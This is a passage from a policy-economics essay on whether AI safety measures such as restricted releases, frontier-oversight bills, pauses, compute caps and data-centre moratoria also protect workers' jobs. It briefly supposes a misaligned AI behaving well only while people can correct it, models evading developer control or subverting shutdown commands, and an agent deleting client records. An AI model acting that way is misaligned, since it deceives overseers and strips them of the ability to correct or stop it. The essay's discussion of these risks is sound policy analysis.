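The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which the planner collects only if AI has proved harmless, discounted by $\delta$. The total is positive as long as

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

(Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff above gives a plus.) Suppose the damage is three times the benefit and $\delta$ is 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 33%. Being able to learn raises the limit to 49%. Adopting AI can be worthwhile even when the expected payoff in the first period is negative, because the planner can stop if it goes badly and continue if it goes well.

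In Gans's model, a planner who can reverse adoption does best by adopting either fully or not at all, which supports fast release. Adoption is gradual when the planner cannot reverse it. An optimistic planner then holds back somewhat in the first period for fear of being stuck with a harmful technology, while a mildly pessimistic one allows some use in order to learn. If laboratory tests can reveal harm without any public use, early adoption is no longer needed for learning. Gans then finds a version of Acemoglu and Lensman's delay for optimistic planners who cannot reverse adoption.

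Testers can check whether a model will help someone make a pathogen before the public can use it. They are much less able to predict how students will change their habits or which jobs employers will cut, because those effects depend on how millions of people respond to one another. Gans's argument is therefore most persuasive for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as disinformation and job loss, which are serious but leave a government able to change course.

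If the damage from a catastrophe is 1,000 times the benefit of adoption, a planner who cannot learn should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 0.1%. Learning raises that limit to 0.19%, so the information has some value, but far too little to justify a gamble. Even the 0.19% limit is generous, because it assumes that the planner survives into the second period to use what they have learned.

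The absence of disaster in the first period, which both models treat as evidence of safety, may also be misleading. That inference works for a medicine whose side effects appear in a fixed share of patients, but a misaligned AI system might behave well for as long as people could correct it. Several safe years with one system are also limited evidence about a successor with new abilities. Widespread use can still reveal weaknesses that testers missed, and people who have seen small failures may be better prepared for large ones. So gradual release probably helps with job loss and with misuse that starts small, but it is a poor way to find out whether an AI system would try to take control.

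### Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also release a model early to only a few users who have a reason to need it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not put it on general sale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that access went to a group of technology companies through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The model was extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

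*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the first users included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software, along with more than 40 other organisations. It also reports that Anthropic paid for their access so that they could strengthen existing code. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Everyone else, including small software firms and criminals, had no access to the model.

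This was a sensible design for limiting misuse, because it let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. A general delay would have kept the model from both groups, and both would have started from the same place when it ended. The benefit was temporary, since other developers would eventually build similar models, and it depended on partners fixing what they found and on nobody stealing the model. Weaknesses in software outside the group's reach may have remained. Still, this use of delay answers much of the build-up argument, because some of the people who most needed to prepare could use the model to do so.

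The restriction did not reduce the risk of losing control of the model inside Anthropic, because the company had already trained it and its own staff could still use it. At most, having fewer outside users meant fewer places where a misaligned model could do damage.

Withholding Mythos Preview also unintentionally protected jobs, though only slightly. It was a general-purpose model, so withholding its hacking skills meant withholding everything else it could do. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that customers could buy, according to figures quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeed. Employers who wanted the better model for programming had to wait. But they could still use Opus 4.6 in the meantime, and a delay of a few months is short compared with the decades in the economists' models. Some of the world's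 largest employers of programmers were also among the partners that received Mythos Preview, although they received it for security work.

Anthropic soon found a way to separate the dangerous skills from the rest. Since September 1, 2026, it has sold a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, while vetted organisations can use a version called Claude Mythos 5.1. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to an Opus model, while Mythos is more permissive. If the safeguards hold, criminals get less help with attacks, and employers can use the model for office work without waiting. The April restriction delayed some automation only because it did not separate dangerous skills from others. The September safeguards are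 better aimed at misuse, but they give office workers no extra time before the model can do their work.

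## Would oversight of frontier models, or a pause, protect jobs?

Federal oversight of frontier models would probably protect office workers' jobs no better than the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 do, because under the main bills before Congress, regulators would look for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### What the tests look for

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a detailed definition of these dangers into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced in July. A catastrophic risk, in that version, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve the model doing one of three things:

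- giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an insurer buys a model that handles claims as well as its staff do, and dismisses 1,000 claims handlers. The model has not helped anyone build a weapon, hacked anything or escaped control. It would pass every test based on this definition, and it should, because it is doing what the insurer bought it to do. Lost pay across the economy could easily exceed $1 billion, but it would result from thousands of lawful decisions by separate employers.

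The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident. But slow damage to the job market would not have counted under the draft either. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the risks that assessors would examine as cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control.

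A model's ability to replace people might even help it pass the assessment. Under the July bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The bill does not define "benefit", but a firm's savings on wages would probably count.

Safety testing can protect jobs by accident, as the withholding of Claude Mythos Preview briefly did. But a regulator that blocked a model for safety reasons would presumably allow its release once the developer had restricted its dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic did with Fable.

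### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They are the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised; the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican.

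| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do | Likely effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Very little |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a developer needs before release | A delay before employers get each new model |
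| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Slower improvement, if the regulator uses the limits |

Requiring approval before release delays a model without limiting what it can do. If each review took three months, employers would get each model about three months later, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. Any job losses among claims handlers would therefore come about three months later than they would without reviews.

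The SAFE AI Act could do more, because it would let the government require developers to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs to development. Such limits would act on the shared cause of job loss and catastrophic risk before a model reaches the developer's staff or customers, so they would slow the arrival of models that can replace more people. But the regulator would choose the limits with safety in mind. A developer that could show its next model was safe would have a good argument for looser limits, even if the model threatened many jobs.

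Timing is a problem for both job loss and catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues note that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A claims handler who lost their job to a model could not use this rule, because the insurer intended the model to do that work.

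Hashim and colleagues mention no labour provision in any of the three bills. Their comparison is short and could have omitted a minor clause, but the sponsors' own explanations have the same emphasis. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, discusses public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, but not jobs.

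The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act included provisions from bills on AI education and the workforce, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then introduced only what *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the draft's "frontier-oversight core", so the workforce measures were probably dropped. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that their July bill generally preserved the states' authority over how people deploy and use AI, so a state could still try to restrict automation.

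Safety campaigners have been asking Congress for much the same thing. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum demands: binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). The letter includes no demands about jobs, although one signatory, Economic Security Project Action, is best known for promoting guaranteed income.

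### Bills that would count the jobs

One older bill covers both harms. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a federal programme to test advanced systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines to include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, and a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says the programme would also have to assess systems that can work alone for long periods and match or exceed human thinking in most fields. Those systems are also the most likely to replace people.

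Testing whether a model will damage the labour market is much harder than testing whether it can help someone make a weapon. An evaluator can ask a model for a pathogen recipe and have a biologist judge the answer. But the number of claims handlers who lose their jobs depends on the model's price, how quickly insurers reorganise, and whether cheaper insurance brings in more customers. An evaluator could measure how much of a claims handler's work the model can do, which would give Congress a useful early warning but a poor forecast of unemployment.

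*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes several other bills that focus on employers and jobs. Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, has also co-introduced a bill that would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and official forecasts of which occupations automation will affect. It would also study a rapid retraining programme. A third bill would have Congress's auditors study the jobs that AI creates, eliminates or changes.

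A safety regulator would learn almost nothing from these reports, because a model's record of replacing clerks doesn't show whether it would evade control. The reports might also miss much of the harm to workers. The gap for young people in the ADP payroll data seems to come mostly from reduced hiring, and a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoff to report. Employers would also have to judge whether AI was a substantial factor, and could blame a weak economy when that suited them. Reports on unfilled entry-level posts, or on hiring by occupation, would better fit the evidence so far.

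### What would a pause freeze?

Since a pause leaves existing models on sale, its value to workers depends on how much work those models can already do.

The Remote Labor Index is a rough measure of how much freelance work AI agents can do. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

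Let $r$ be the share of projects that the best existing model can do, and $R$ the share that the best model would be able to do by the end of the period if development continued. Employers will not hand over everything a model can do, so let $u$ be the fraction of it that they do hand over, and $d$ the share of projects that AI has already taken. Then

$$\text{still to come from existing models} = u\,r - d$$

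$$\text{held back by a pause} = u\,(R - r)$$

The index rose by about 3 percentage points a month between the two results. If that pace continued for a year, $R$ would be about 77%. If employers handed over half of what AI can do, existing models would take about 21% of the projects, including those they have already taken, and a one-year pause would hold back another 18%. A six-month pause would hold back only 9%. The pause would have to last a little over a year to hold back as much work as existing models could take.

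Progress may not continue in a straight line, and one half is only an illustrative value for $u$. $d$ is also unknown, although it is probably small for the newest model, which customers have had for less than a month. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than whole jobs, because they usually have a brief and a finished product. A claims handler's job also includes dealing with upset customers and noticing colleagues' mistakes.

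The same figures suggest that a pause in October 2025 would have protected far more work. The best model now scores 41.3 points, 38.8 of which were gained in the following year. Each new release leaves less work for a later pause to protect. This gives people worried about jobs one reason to want a pause soon, but it also means that a pause can't replace help for workers whom existing models displace.

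A pause also only delays AI development, unless a permanent limit follows. The delay gives displaced workers some extra time to move to other work, but the models by Beraja and Zorzi and by Lehr and Restrepo support more gradual automation over a decade or more, and a one-year pause would provide only a little of that slowdown.

Nor does a pause freeze everything about an existing model. Suppose a project would cost $P$ if a person did it. Having the model try first costs $c$, checking the result costs $v$, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails, the firm pays a person after all. Trying the model first is cheaper when

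$$c + v + (1-p)P < P \quad \text{or} \quad c + v < pP$$

If an AI model has a 2.5% chance of completing a $1,000 project, a firm could spend up to $25 on trying the model and checking its work and still break even on average. At 41.3%, it could spend up to $413. A pause stops developers from raising the success rate with a stronger model, but engineers can still give an existing model better tools and firms can still find cheaper ways to check its work, so displacement could keep rising for years after the last new model is released.

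### A ban at human level

The most far-reaching bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites only the risks of loss of control and deadly misuse as reasons for the bill, even though Sanders has separately warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs.

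The definition could nevertheless make the ban a powerful remedy for job loss. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two ways for a system to qualify. One is the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other is the ability to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which also covers a system that developers could easily modify to reach that level. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the threshold as a system that exceeds human ability, but the difference matters greatly to workers, because an employer could replace a claims handler with software that is only equally good if it costs less.

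In the model by Growiec and colleagues, labour's share of income collapses once AI can do every essential task alone. If a regulator enforced the ban at human level, the economy would not reach that point. No measure in the three oversight bills would protect nearly as much work.

How many jobs the ban would protect depends on how regulators interpret "a broad range". Fable 5.2 already matches or beats professionals on about two in five of the index's projects, which come from many fields. A strict regulator could call that a broad range and order the model destroyed, which would take away a tool that employers already use. A lenient one could decide that the range isn't broad enough, because the model fails on the rest, and let developers keep improving it until it succeeded on nearly all the projects. Most of the job displacement from general-purpose models could then happen without violating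 the ban.

The ban would also not cover narrow systems. A model that could only handle insurance claims would never match people across a broad range of tasks, but it could still replace most claims handlers, and other narrow models could replace most translators and bookkeepers. The ban would therefore be much better at keeping AI from replacing workers everywhere at once than at protecting any one occupation. Fortune judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

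In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such an agreement could be a valuable safety measure if outsiders can verify it. It would do very little for jobs, because an AI system could stay within the limits and still do any desk job as well as a person.

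Their suggested yardstick adds a complication. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, the limit could be bad for workers, because companies would have a reason to stop improving prediction and spend the money on skills that employers pay for, such as fixing software. That shift in spending is speculative,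 because nobody has tried such a limit.

### When safety work helps employers

Some safety work makes it easier to use models in place of people. In the inequality above, making a model more reliable raises $p$, and making its mistakes rarer or easier to spot lowers $v$ because the model needs less checking. For example, a bookkeeping agent that occasionally deletes a client's records needs someone to watch it. If researchers find a way to prevent the deletions, the firm may no longer need that person.

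Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but its safeguards later let it put Fable on general sale, so safety work clearly widened deployment in that case. Nobody has measured how many jobs the wider sale eliminated, and the number may be small so far.

The effect on jobs also depends on the kind of safety work. Teaching a model to refuse requests for pathogens does not change how it fills in a spreadsheet, but its work could improve a lot if it learns to follow instructions faithfully over a long task or to admit when it is unsure. The Sanders and Casar bill includes both kinds of safety work. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks, which few employers need. It would also supervise the removal of the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and a firm would be more willing to let an agent run its accounts overnight if it could rely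 on being able to switch the agent off.

Effective safety rules could therefore increase the need for income support, much as replacing CFCs with HFCs led to a second agreement on warming. That isn't a good reason to leave models unreliable, because an economy full of agents that nobody can trust would be dangerous, and the people watching them would have unpleasant jobs.

A pause might have a similar side effect. If developers could not spend money on training stronger models, they might spend it on selling existing ones, by hiring sales staff, building versions for particular industries and cutting prices. They could also use their training chips to run models for customers, which would lower $c$. But investors have funded these companies partly in the hope of much stronger models. If a pause made that seem unlikely, they might invest less, leaving developers with less to spend on everything.

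We can only guess which of these would happen, since no government has yet stopped frontier development. The slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic reported are poor evidence, because they affected only some reinforcement learning and the companies could continue the rest. A government that wanted a pause to help workers as well could combine it with a tax on automation, so that money moving into sales did not speed up displacement.

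### Who has to take part

A country can support its displaced workers on its own, but a pause needs rivals to join, and the heads of leading laboratories have made their support conditional for this reason. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both men have a commercial interest in not stopping alone, but the problem is still real. Sanders and Casar also accept that other countries must be involved, since their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad.

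An American pause would still help even if no other country joined. The strongest models come from American companies, so a pause would delay the frontier until foreign developers caught up. It would also slow the displacement of office workers in other countries whose employers buy American models, so some of the workers it protected would have had no say in the decision.

Once foreign developers caught up, job loss and catastrophic risk would call for different responses. The United States could protect much domestic work by forbidding American employers to use the new foreign models, although American exporters would then compete with firms that used them. But no rule about American workplaces would stop someone from using a foreign model to help start a pandemic. The data-centre moratorium bill would use trade to spread both kinds of protection. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep.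 Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, it would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that address existential risk and protect workers.

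## Would limits on computing power protect wages as well as safety?

A limit on chips or data centres would slow nearly everything people do with AI, so it could in principle help protect both wages and safety. Developers need a lot of compute to train a frontier model, run the experiments that lead to the next one, and run many copies of a model at once. With less compute, they would reach dangerous capabilities later, which would give safety researchers longer to prepare, and a stolen or runaway model would have fewer machines to run on. A chip shortage would also affect the development of models and developers' internal use of them, which workplace rules don't cover.

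The argument that limits on computing power would protect wages takes longer to make than the safety argument, because it requires explaining why anyone would pay a person to do work that a machine does better.

### The doctor and the engineer

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished with clarifications in 2026), the economist Noah Smith imagines an AI that is better than people at everything. An hour of compute produces $1,000 of value if the AI sees a patient and $2,000 if it does electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. Compute is limited, so someone has to choose which of these jobs the AI does.

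| What the AI does | AI produces | Human doctor produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the patient | $1,000 | $0 (out of work) | $1,000 |
| Works as an engineer | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The human keeps the job despite being five times worse at it, because the AI has something better to do. Let $V$ be what the compute would produce in its next-best use. If the doctor has no other work to go to, it makes sense for the AI to take over the appointment only when

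$$V + 200 < 1000$$

$V$ has to fall below $800, which could happen if compute became so plentiful that the AI ran out of valuable engineering to do. In that case, a cap on compute would keep the doctor employed.

Smith doubts that abundant AI alone would do this. He argues that a world with more AI would be richer and want more things, so the value of AI's best uses would keep rising. He worries more that data centres will take the energy and land that people need. In 2026 he wrote that readers could take the post as an argument for some limit on data centres, perhaps one less strict than the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders favours.

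In his example, protecting the doctor by limiting compute also lowers total output. With a second hour of compute, the AI could do both jobs and produce $3,000, compared with $2,200 when it has only one hour. Leaving aside the price of the extra chips, the winners could pay the doctor the lost $200 and still be $800 better off, and the patient would get better care. On these numbers, limiting compute is a poor substitute for compensating the doctor, but it may be worth doing if nobody will pay the compensation.

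### What more compute does to pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, one of the two economists behind *Optimal Gradualism*, sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, AI can eventually do any kind of work, given enough compute. He measures each worker's skill in compute-equivalent units (CEU), meaning the compute that a machine would need to replicate the most demanding task the worker can do. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, a worker who competes with it earns

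$$\text{wage} = A \times \text{CEU}$$

where $A$ is the price of compute, or the extra output from one more unit of it. Employers will not pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Some people earn less than this. Smith's doctor is an example, since a fifth of an hour of compute would replicate $200 of doctoring but is worth $400 in engineering. The low wage is the reason nobody automates the job.

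Let $H$ be the compute needed to replicate every worker in the economy and $Q$ the compute that machines have. Then labour's share of national income can be no higher than

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}$$

Suppose there are a billion workers and a machine needs $10^{15}$ operations per second to replicate each of them, so $H$ is $10^{24}$. If machines also have $10^{24}$, labour's share of income is at most 50%. If they have $10^{26}$, it is at most about 1%. The long-run wage is the same in both cases, because neither $A$ nor the compute needed to replicate a worker has changed. If this economy stopped at the lower figure, labour's share would be much larger only because total output would be about 98% smaller.

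A cap on compute hurts workers even more in Restrepo's second version of the model, where AI also does scientific research. Better technology then makes people as well as AI more productive, so wages rise as compute grows. How fast they rise depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If technology improves with the square root of compute, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute raises wages about tenfold.

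These long-run results depend on compute growing without limit, which a cap would prevent. Under a cap, compute might stop growing long before AI had taken over all the essential work, so the transition matters more here. Restrepo describes two ways it could go.

If compute is the bottleneck, firms know how to automate a job before they have the chips to do it. AI then takes over one task at a time, starting with those that need the least compute. Total wages rise throughout, but while AI is taking over a task, the pay of people who do that work gradually falls with the price of compute, then recovers once they have moved to other tasks.

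If algorithms are the bottleneck, chips are plentiful and automating a task depends on someone working out how to use them. Once a developer works out how to automate claims handling, every insurer can do it. Employment in that task falls at once, and pay may fall too. When AI becomes able to do the last task in an occupation, pay in that occupation always drops suddenly.

A cap makes the gradual path more likely, which matters a lot if people are as slow to change jobs as *Optimal Gradualism* found. But a proof in Restrepo's appendix counts against a cap by showing that more compute never lowers total wages in the model, whatever the state of algorithms. More compute can even raise them, because machines that take over some tasks can make the remaining human work more valuable. A cap would help the claims handlers whose work AI was about to take, but it would hold back the pay of people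 whose work AI was making more productive. Whether a cap is worth having for workers depends on how much weight the claims handlers' losses get, which can't be determined from total wages.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo proves that workers as a group would eventually earn more than in a world with no automation by AI, but this does not show that they would gain from today's starting point, where some work is already automated. Wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power that workers would no longer be paid what they contribute. They also point out that chips have been improving more slowly, so compute might stop growing even without a legal cap.

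### Electricity and land

Restrepo's reassuring results mostly assume that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that his proof about total wages fails if production also needs other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Smith illustrates the danger with horses, which were still good at pulling things after cars arrived. But they needed stables on city land and people to look after them, and owners found more profitable uses for both. People need energy, though they don't need compute. If the owners of AI could turn almost any amount of energy into valuable output, they might bid up its price until ordinary people, even doctors whom AI never replaced, struggled to afford fuel, manufactured goods or food.

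The software entrepreneur Steve Newman pressed Smith on this in 2024, in emails that Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a society that cared only about output wouldn't put all its resources into more chip factories, leaving nothing for people. Smith agreed that this was possible if energy could be turned into compute cheaply enough. He thought a limit on the energy that goes to data centres would prevent it. He also liked the idea of nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to citizens. But he was unsure whether governments would need to act, because the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years and could hold AI back by itself.

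American data centres are nowhere near crowding people out of the energy market altogether, though their growth is enough to affect some people's bills. Fortune reported in May 2026 that they use about 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and could use 12% by 2028.

This version of the wage case also calls for a different limit from the one safety requires. If a developer built a data centre with its own power station on land nobody else wanted, it would take no electricity from households, and Smith's concern would largely disappear. But the data centre could still train a dangerous model, so someone worried about catastrophe would want to limit its chips, however clean and cheap its power was.

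### The moratorium bill

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. It covers any site that developers use to build or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts each, regardless of the owner's stated purpose.

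Twenty megawatts is small for an AI data centre, but it is enough to matter. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts and does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022 could manage. Then a 20-megawatt site holds about 14,000 chips, and the time it needs for a training run of $10^{26}$ operations is

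$$\frac{10^{26}}{14{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or a little under seven months. Newer chips would do it faster. A threshold much higher than 20 megawatts would let a developer train a very capable model at a site the law ignored.

The freeze would leave existing data centres running, so it would not take away AI systems that employers already use. It would limit how many more copies developers could run, and the ban on upgrades would presumably stop owners from swapping old chips for better ones.

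Construction could resume only after Congress passed further laws that met all the conditions, which cover both safety and workers' interests. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. There would also have to be policies to prevent job displacement due to AI, and the public would have to share in the wealth that AI companies generate. New data centres could not raise people's bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and win the consent of local communities.

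These conditions are looser than they look. Congress could probably count a modest retraining scheme as a policy to prevent displacement, although a strict reading would require preventing all displacement, which no policy could do. The safety review applies only to the release of models, so once the freeze ended, a developer could run models in a new data centre for its own staff without anyone's approval. A later Congress could also repeal the freeze without meeting any of the conditions.

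The bill's reporting rules might be more durable. The Energy Department would publish quarterly figures for each AI data centre, including its energy use and its temporary and permanent jobs, and could inspect sites to check compliance. A list of large sites and their power use would be very helpful to a safety regulator, even though the required figures do not include the number of chips or the models trained on them.

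The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, presents this as a way to promote international coordination on safety. The ban would start on the day the bill became law, when few countries, if any, would qualify for exports and the United States itself would not yet have the laws it required of others.

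### Why voters turned against data centres

Congress has not passed the moratorium, but some towns have passed their own limits. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures involving data centres and sided against the data centres in 40 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*; Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas*). A later article by Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, puts the count at 46 of 47.

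Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio towns banned all data centres. A Wisconsin community voted to require a referendum on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Statewide limits have been harder to enact. Maine's legislature passed a pause on construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

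Most opponents of data centres worry about their surroundings and their bills. In a Pew survey of 10,548 adults from the summer (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*), 54% said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, 50% for home energy costs and 49% for the quality of life nearby. Only 24% said they were mostly bad for local jobs.

Pew asked respondents to judge a list of effects, while Gallup let opponents give their reasons in their own words, which is a better guide to motives. According to Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026), half mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. About one in five mentioned higher utility bills. Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* reports that 12% mentioned worries about jobs, including AI replacing people,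 and 13% mentioned concerns about AI such as misuse, ethics and privacy. Gallup surveyed people across the country in April, so the voters in these towns may have had a somewhat different mix of reasons. But there is little sign that their main motive was fear of either unemployment or catastrophe.

People who vote against a data centre because of the noise may still worry about AI. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

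Opponents' motives matter because companies can respond to them without giving up any compute. A developer could pay for new power lines, recycle its water and build further from houses. It could also do without subsidies, a grievance that Ruddock (2026) describes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion, and the state's incoming senator, James Talarico, has called for ending it. Such changes might satisfy many opponents while leaving the supply of compute, and with it the threats to both wages and safety, about the same.

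A ban in one town mostly moves a data centre to another. If enough places refuse, developers will face delays and higher costs, which would slow the growth of compute a little. Four of the Ohio towns set their limit in megawatts, so a company could keep a site at 24 megawatts and still add computing power by installing better chips every few years.

### Building elsewhere

A national freeze has a similar problem on a larger scale. Developers could put their new data centres in Canada, Norway or the Gulf, and American employers could use them over the internet. Smith's argument depends on the AI industry's total compute. If the same chips were installed abroad, AI would still have enough compute to replace the doctor, and the office worker's job in Ohio would be no safer. The freeze might even increase catastrophic risk, because developers would be training their strongest models where American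 inspectors couldn't go.

Sanders's export ban is a serious answer because American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, and a foreign data centre would have trouble replacing them quickly. The Montreal Protocol similarly used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. But *Section by Section* describes the ban as covering chips of American origin, and factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design, so the ban's reach would depend on how officials treated those chips. A long ban would also give other countries a strong reason to develop their own chips, and the United States would have less influence over how they used them.

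If the ban held, it would do more for safety and wages than the domestic freeze, because it would limit the amount of compute worldwide. If the ban failed, the freeze would do little for either, and American builders would have lost the work.

### The building jobs

Losing that work is awkward for a measure meant partly to protect jobs. Trapnell lists jobs, investment, infrastructure and property tax revenue among the benefits data centres can bring, and Gallup found that people who favour a data centre in their area mostly cite economic benefits. A freeze would almost immediately stop electricians and construction workers from starting new projects. The office workers it protected would benefit later, and most would never know it had helped them.

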